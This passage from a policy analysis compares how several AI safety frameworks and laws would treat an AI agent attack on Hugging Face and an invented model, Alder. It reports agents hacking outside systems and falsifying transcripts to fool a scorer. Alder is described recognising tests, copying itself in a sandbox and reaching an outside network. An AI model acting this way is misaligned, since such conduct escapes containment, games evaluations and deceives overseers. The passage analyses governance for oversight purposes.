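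Whether the attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. On Apollo's scale it would count as a deviation rather than a "bounded loss of control", because nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near $1.4 billion. Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control fits better. Staff had a working off switch throughout, but they didn't know they needed to use it, so they could not halt the agents in time to prevent serious harm to another company.

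The attack was therefore a real loss of control for OpenAI, though it was brief and people could reverse it. It is weak evidence that models have hidden long-term plans, because the agents were working toward a passing score and, in the cases the researchers saw, altered transcripts to fool the scorer rather than the staff. The attack is much stronger evidence that an ordinary, narrow goal can lead hundreds of agents to do something that no one wanted.

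September's breach also suggests that better containment is not enough. OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its research systems when another model found a way out. Faster monitoring limited the consequences, which is a reason to invest in it. But researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

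### Whether anyone had to report the attack

The most relevant EU rule is the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and published the news the next day. Officials say the company told the Commission before the public knew. If the deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI met it, although the AI Office later found the information insufficient.

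The deadline was arguably earlier. On 5 July staff, who had already traced agents' activity in the package store to ExploitGym, found that someone had taken over the store with full administrator rights. If that takeover was a serious breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the attackers got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could reply that no outsider had been harmed and that it had closed the gaps. The Code doesn't specify how serious a breach of the developer's own systems must be to require a report. This uncertainty is a problem because such breaches may be the best early warning.

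The Act also applies more clearly here than it would to an attack by unreleased models alone. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would struggle to argue that the model was not on the market, even though the unreleased one carried out most of the attack. But the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. A report in early July might have prompted questions about why testing had resumed, but the office could not yet have demanded answers.

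California's law probably didn't require a report, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was not catastrophic. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exemption in the clause on deception, which covers only tests designed to bring deception out. Some agents falsified their transcripts in ExploitGym, which measured hacking rather than deception.

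A regulator could have argued that this was deception against the developer that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's best answer would be that the agents meant to deceive an automated scorer and never tried to escape human monitoring. Such distinctions are hard to apply within 15 days, since investigators needed weeks to establish what the agents had intended. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but that the work isn't finished. The public record shows that the state had no clear right to hear about the attack, but not that OpenAI concealed it, since the company says it contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

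### Whether OpenAI had passed its Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt development, as it must at the Critical level for self-improvement.

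In late July several critics thought the attack met this definition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but noted that the phrase about severity leaves room for dispute. To meet it, for example, the agents might have needed to find an unknown flaw in the core of an operating system.

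OpenAI's later report makes the first route look unproven. The agents exploited several previously unknown flaws, but the flaw they used on 19 July to take over a machine through the core of its operating system was already public. They also attacked only a handful of systems, not "many".

The second route is closer. OpenAI concluded in its own report that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody directed them step by step. The company could fairly object that exposed credentials made the attack easier. It could also object that about 700 agents did together what no single model had been shown to do. That objection is weaker, because anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many, and a threshold that ignores this would miss the danger the attack revealed.

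OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models had reached Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which took no part in the attack. It gave no rating for the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

The critics therefore have a strong case under the second route, but the wording is too loose to prove it. OpenAI did stop all training and use of the unreleased model on 25 July. Because it did so without declaring that the model had reached the level, it avoided the framework's requirement to specify what safeguards would be good enough before development could start again.

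## How the frameworks compare on one worked case

The AI model Alder and its developer are invented so that the facts stay the same under each set of rules. The attack on Hugging Face would make a poor test case, because people still dispute what it showed and the AI Office gained its powers only afterwards.

Only the developer's own staff use Alder. It makes their research 2.5 times as fast as in 2024, and this pace has lasted three months. In a sandbox it completes 60% of a set of self-replication tasks, such as renting a server or copying weights. Its written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that it is probably in a test. It once reached an outside network through a misconfigured setting, and staff cut the connection after two hours. It did not attack or hide anything, and nobody was hurt.

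The developer trained Alder with more than 10^26 operations and earns well over $500 million a year. It has signed the EU Code and sells other models in Europe and California.

### The EU Code

The Code probably applies if Alder is a more heavily trained version of a model on sale in Europe, but not if the developer trained Alder separately and never means to sell it.

Suppose it does. The speed-up crosses no threshold, because signatories don't have to set a tier for it. On replication, Alder has passed the first of the example tiers given earlier, which covers single steps of self-copying. The second tier requires completing the whole sequence in at least half of attempts. If the four steps are independent and Alder succeeds at each 60% of the time, it would complete the sequence in about 13% of attempts. Adding a safety margin of 20 points raises that to 33%, which is still below the second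 tier. If the developer had set that tier at 30%, Alder would have reached it with the same margin.

Alder's remarks about tests make these scores less reliable. Samwald and colleagues define deception to include detecting a test and underperforming on it. Alder detects tests, but nobody knows whether it underperforms on them. The Code allows lighter tests during development, and these don't have to meet its standard for ruling out underperformance.

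The network contact could lead to stricter testing. If this near miss materially undermined the justification in an existing Model Report, the developer would have to do a full assessment, normally with outside evaluators, even if it was releasing nothing new. It would also have to repair the sandbox or replace it with something equally effective.

The Code doesn't settle whether two hours of harmless contact with an outside network count as a "serious cybersecurity breach", so it is unclear whether the developer must report the contact within five days. "Near miss" seems the more natural description, and near misses have no reporting deadline. The developer may continue development if it finds the risks acceptable by its own published criteria. If the AI Act covers the model, the AI Office can challenge that finding and impose fines.

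### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Alder's speed-up matters most under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model is High for self-improvement if it helps every researcher as much as a good research engineer would. Adding an assistant as productive as the researcher would double output, so a 2.5-fold speed-up is probably above the High level if Alder causes most of it. That speed-up is only half the pace required for the Critical level.

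OpenAI would then have to protect the weights to its High security standard, and development could continue. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. If the pace of research doubled every six months, it would reach five times the 2024 rate in six months. The framework doesn't specify how far ahead the forecast must look, so OpenAI could decide that six months was too distant to count.

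The replication score has no automatic consequence, because replication is only a research category. OpenAI suggests responding to the test recognition by finding a better way of testing or assuming a cautious upper bound. If Alder is also High for cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment in place before large-scale internal use. The facts above don't include Alder's hacking ability, but a model this useful for programming may well qualify.

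OpenAI's newer practices are stricter. Since the July attack, it has extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools, and staff could use Alder for ordinary work only after a safety review. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, is less helpful because Alder falls between two of its tiers. A tier 1 model can tell that it is being tested if prompted, and a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection. Alder sometimes notices tests without prompting but has not evaded detection.

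Outsiders might not learn any of this, because OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", which may not include a model that only staff use. Employees can request a summary of the results, so they could know more than a regulator. Outside assessors have wider access, but thezvi reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

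Alder's speed-up is large enough for Anthropic's test of a sustained doubling, but only the part due to AI counts. If AI accounts for a share *s* of the extra 1.5, the pace due to AI is

1 + 1.5*s*

which reaches 2 when *s* is two-thirds. At the 80% that METR estimated for Anthropic it would be 2.2, above the threshold, and at 60% it would be 1.9, below it. It is also open to argument whether three months is long enough to be "sustained".

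A risk report, Anthropic's main way of assessing misalignment, could use all the facts in this case. The replication score is evidence of ability, the network contact is evidence about containment, and the remarks about tests are a reason to discount good behaviour. This is the best method of the three for a model like Alder, but its conclusion has no fixed consequence. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if a competitor is close behind, so development could go on. The waiting period Anthropic is now trying out would at least have kept Alder out of research for 14 days first. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could check the report but couldn't order a halt.

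Under Google DeepMind's framework, Alder's ability to recognize tests matters most. Because Alder has this ability and can carry out many of the steps of copying itself, the company could hardly rule out that it would undermine human control. That would put Alder at the first level of instrumental reasoning, where the company relies on an automated monitor. If Alder could also keep a plan out of its written reasoning, it would be at the second level, which has no agreed safeguard.

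The speed-up probably also reaches Google DeepMind's first research threshold, since 2.5 times is "substantially" faster in any ordinary sense, but the company decides whether it does. In September 2025 the company extended safety cases from public launches to large internal deployments of models at its research thresholds, so it would need a safety case for Alder. It aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company hasn't reduced, but it sets no score at which training must stop.

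### California and Shanghai

SB 53 applies to Alder even though the developer doesn't sell it. The developer must assess catastrophic risk before using the model extensively, follow its own framework and send the state a summary every three months. In that time, research advances as far as it would have in seven and a half months at the 2024 pace. None of Alder's features crosses a threshold, because the law has no rule on the pace of research or on self-copying. The network contact isn't reportable either, since Alder neither injured nor deceived anyone. The developer may continue its work, and the attorney general can seek penalties only if it breaks its framework or its reporting duties.

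California also has older laws that don't depend on these definitions. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

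If the argument about deception succeeds, a company could be liable for promises it makes outside the framework it publishes under SB 53. That would give a voluntary document such as the Preparedness Framework some legal force. Alder's developer could face such a claim if it had told the public that its research models couldn't reach the internet.

The fines may be small. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, which would come to $200,000 if a court counted each as one violation. A court might count differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

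Under the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, the replication score matters most. Alder has probably crossed the yellow line for self-replication, as some weaker models had in 2025. Whether it has crossed the red line depends partly on its setting, which is a network it has already left once. The speed-up doesn't count as "uncontrolled" research while people still direct the work. If Alder is still below the red line, development may continue with stronger safeguards and restricted use, though no regulator could punish a developer that ignored these conditions.

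Alder therefore crosses lines in several frameworks for different reasons, but none of them clearly requires its developer to stop. These facts may be more dangerous together than separately. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment from Apollo Research, describes a company that unknowingly uses scheming AI systems, which covertly pursue their own aims, to automate its research or even replace its safety researchers. Alder's speed gives it influence over its successors, and its good behaviour in tests is less reassuring because it can recognise them. A developer could consider both facts together in an Anthropic risk report or an EU risk scenario, but OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement covers only Alder's speed.

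### Changing one fact at a time

Releasing Alder would change the outcome most under the EU rules. They would clearly cover the model, and the developer would have to complete a full assessment, give outside evaluators access and send the AI Office a Model Report. During the 20 business days that the Code suggests for testing, the developer could make progress that would have taken about ten weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's framework would require another safety review, Google DeepMind's would require a safety case for the launch, and the Shanghai framework would limit who could use the model. SB 53 would require a public report on the model. Release wouldn't affect whether Alder meets Anthropic's threshold for acceleration, because it wouldn't make the model better at research.

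If the speed-up reaches five times, only OpenAI's rules require a halt, and only after Alder has caused that pace for "several months". Alder would already have passed Anthropic's threshold. Google DeepMind's second research level depends on whether Alder can replace a whole team at a similar cost, which the pace alone doesn't show. Under the EU Code, a company has reason to reassess its framework if a material change in how it develops models could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. SB 53 still has no applicable rule, and neither does the Shanghai framework as long as people direct the research.

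Suppose instead that during its two hours outside, Alder disables a clinic's computers and a patient is injured. California's law now requires a report within 15 days, and New York's would require one within 72 hours if this happened after 1 January 2027. The EU Code sets a 15-day deadline for reporting a serious injury, but the attack on the clinic would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline would apply first. The injury would not change the result under the companies' thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A single injury therefore affects what the developer must report much more than whether it may continue.

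The EU Code requires a full assessment before the developer publishes Alder's weights, but its security duties for Alder, including the sandbox, end once anyone can download the model. Those duties would then no longer require the developer to contain its own copies. Any model less capable than Alder would also become exempt from the security duties, whichever company made it. The Code lists recall as a possible response to unacceptable risk, but nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

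OpenAI's rules would in effect prevent it from publishing the weights, because it could hardly meet its High security standard for weights it was giving away. The Shanghai framework would also prevent publication, because a developer can't restrict a model that anyone can run. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to reconsider any safety argument that relied on their own monitoring. SB 53 does not ban publication, and it is unclear whether a developer can still "lose" control of a model it has given away.

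### Where other readers differ

Published comparisons mostly support these verdicts, but some readings conflict. METR counted the company frameworks with conditions for halting development two months before Anthropic ended its pledge to pause, so its count may now be too high. Henry Papadatos reads the EU Code more narrowly, and under his reading the Code would not cover Alder even as a version of a model already on sale.

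OpenAI's rule about competitors has caused more disagreement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework is narrower than that, because it sets conditions on any change made in response to a competitor. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise, so Fortune's reading may be close to what happens in practice.

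*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That is true of the compulsory rules. But if Alder can also work autonomously for long periods, OpenAI might require a report on such safeguards because of Alder's research ability alone, though it doesn't promise to.

Company practice on outside testing also varies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said outside testers had finished testing for situational awareness, scheming and hacking before broad internal use. Another said its outside tests came afterwards. For a model like Alder, that timing determines whether outsiders can find a problem before the model starts work on its successor.

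The table shows the position in December 2026. For OpenAI it uses the 2025 levels, because the company has not published their replacement.

| Framework | Place of self-improvement | Basis of the threshold | Internal use | Outside evaluation | Duty to stop | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Cause of loss of control | Capability tiers set by the developer | Unclear for models never sold | Required before sale, with exemptions | Until the developer finds the risk acceptable | Voluntary, but supports a binding Act |
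| OpenAI | Own category | Research ability, or a fivefold pace | Covered for important agents | If OpenAI thinks it necessary | At Critical, until it specifies safeguards | Voluntary; separate governance framework binding in California |
| Anthropic | Own threshold | Twofold pace caused by AI | Covered | Embedded evaluators promised | None if rivals are close | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind | Own category | Faster research, with no number, or automation of a team | Safety case for large deployments | At the company's discretion | No fixed trigger for ending training | Voluntary |
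| SB 53 | Absent | Scale of harm and type of conduct | Covered, with quarterly summaries | Disclosed but not required | None | Binding |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Own category, if uncontrolled | Capability, setting and source of threat | Assessed as part of the setting | The laboratory has tested other developers' models | Above the red line | Voluntary |
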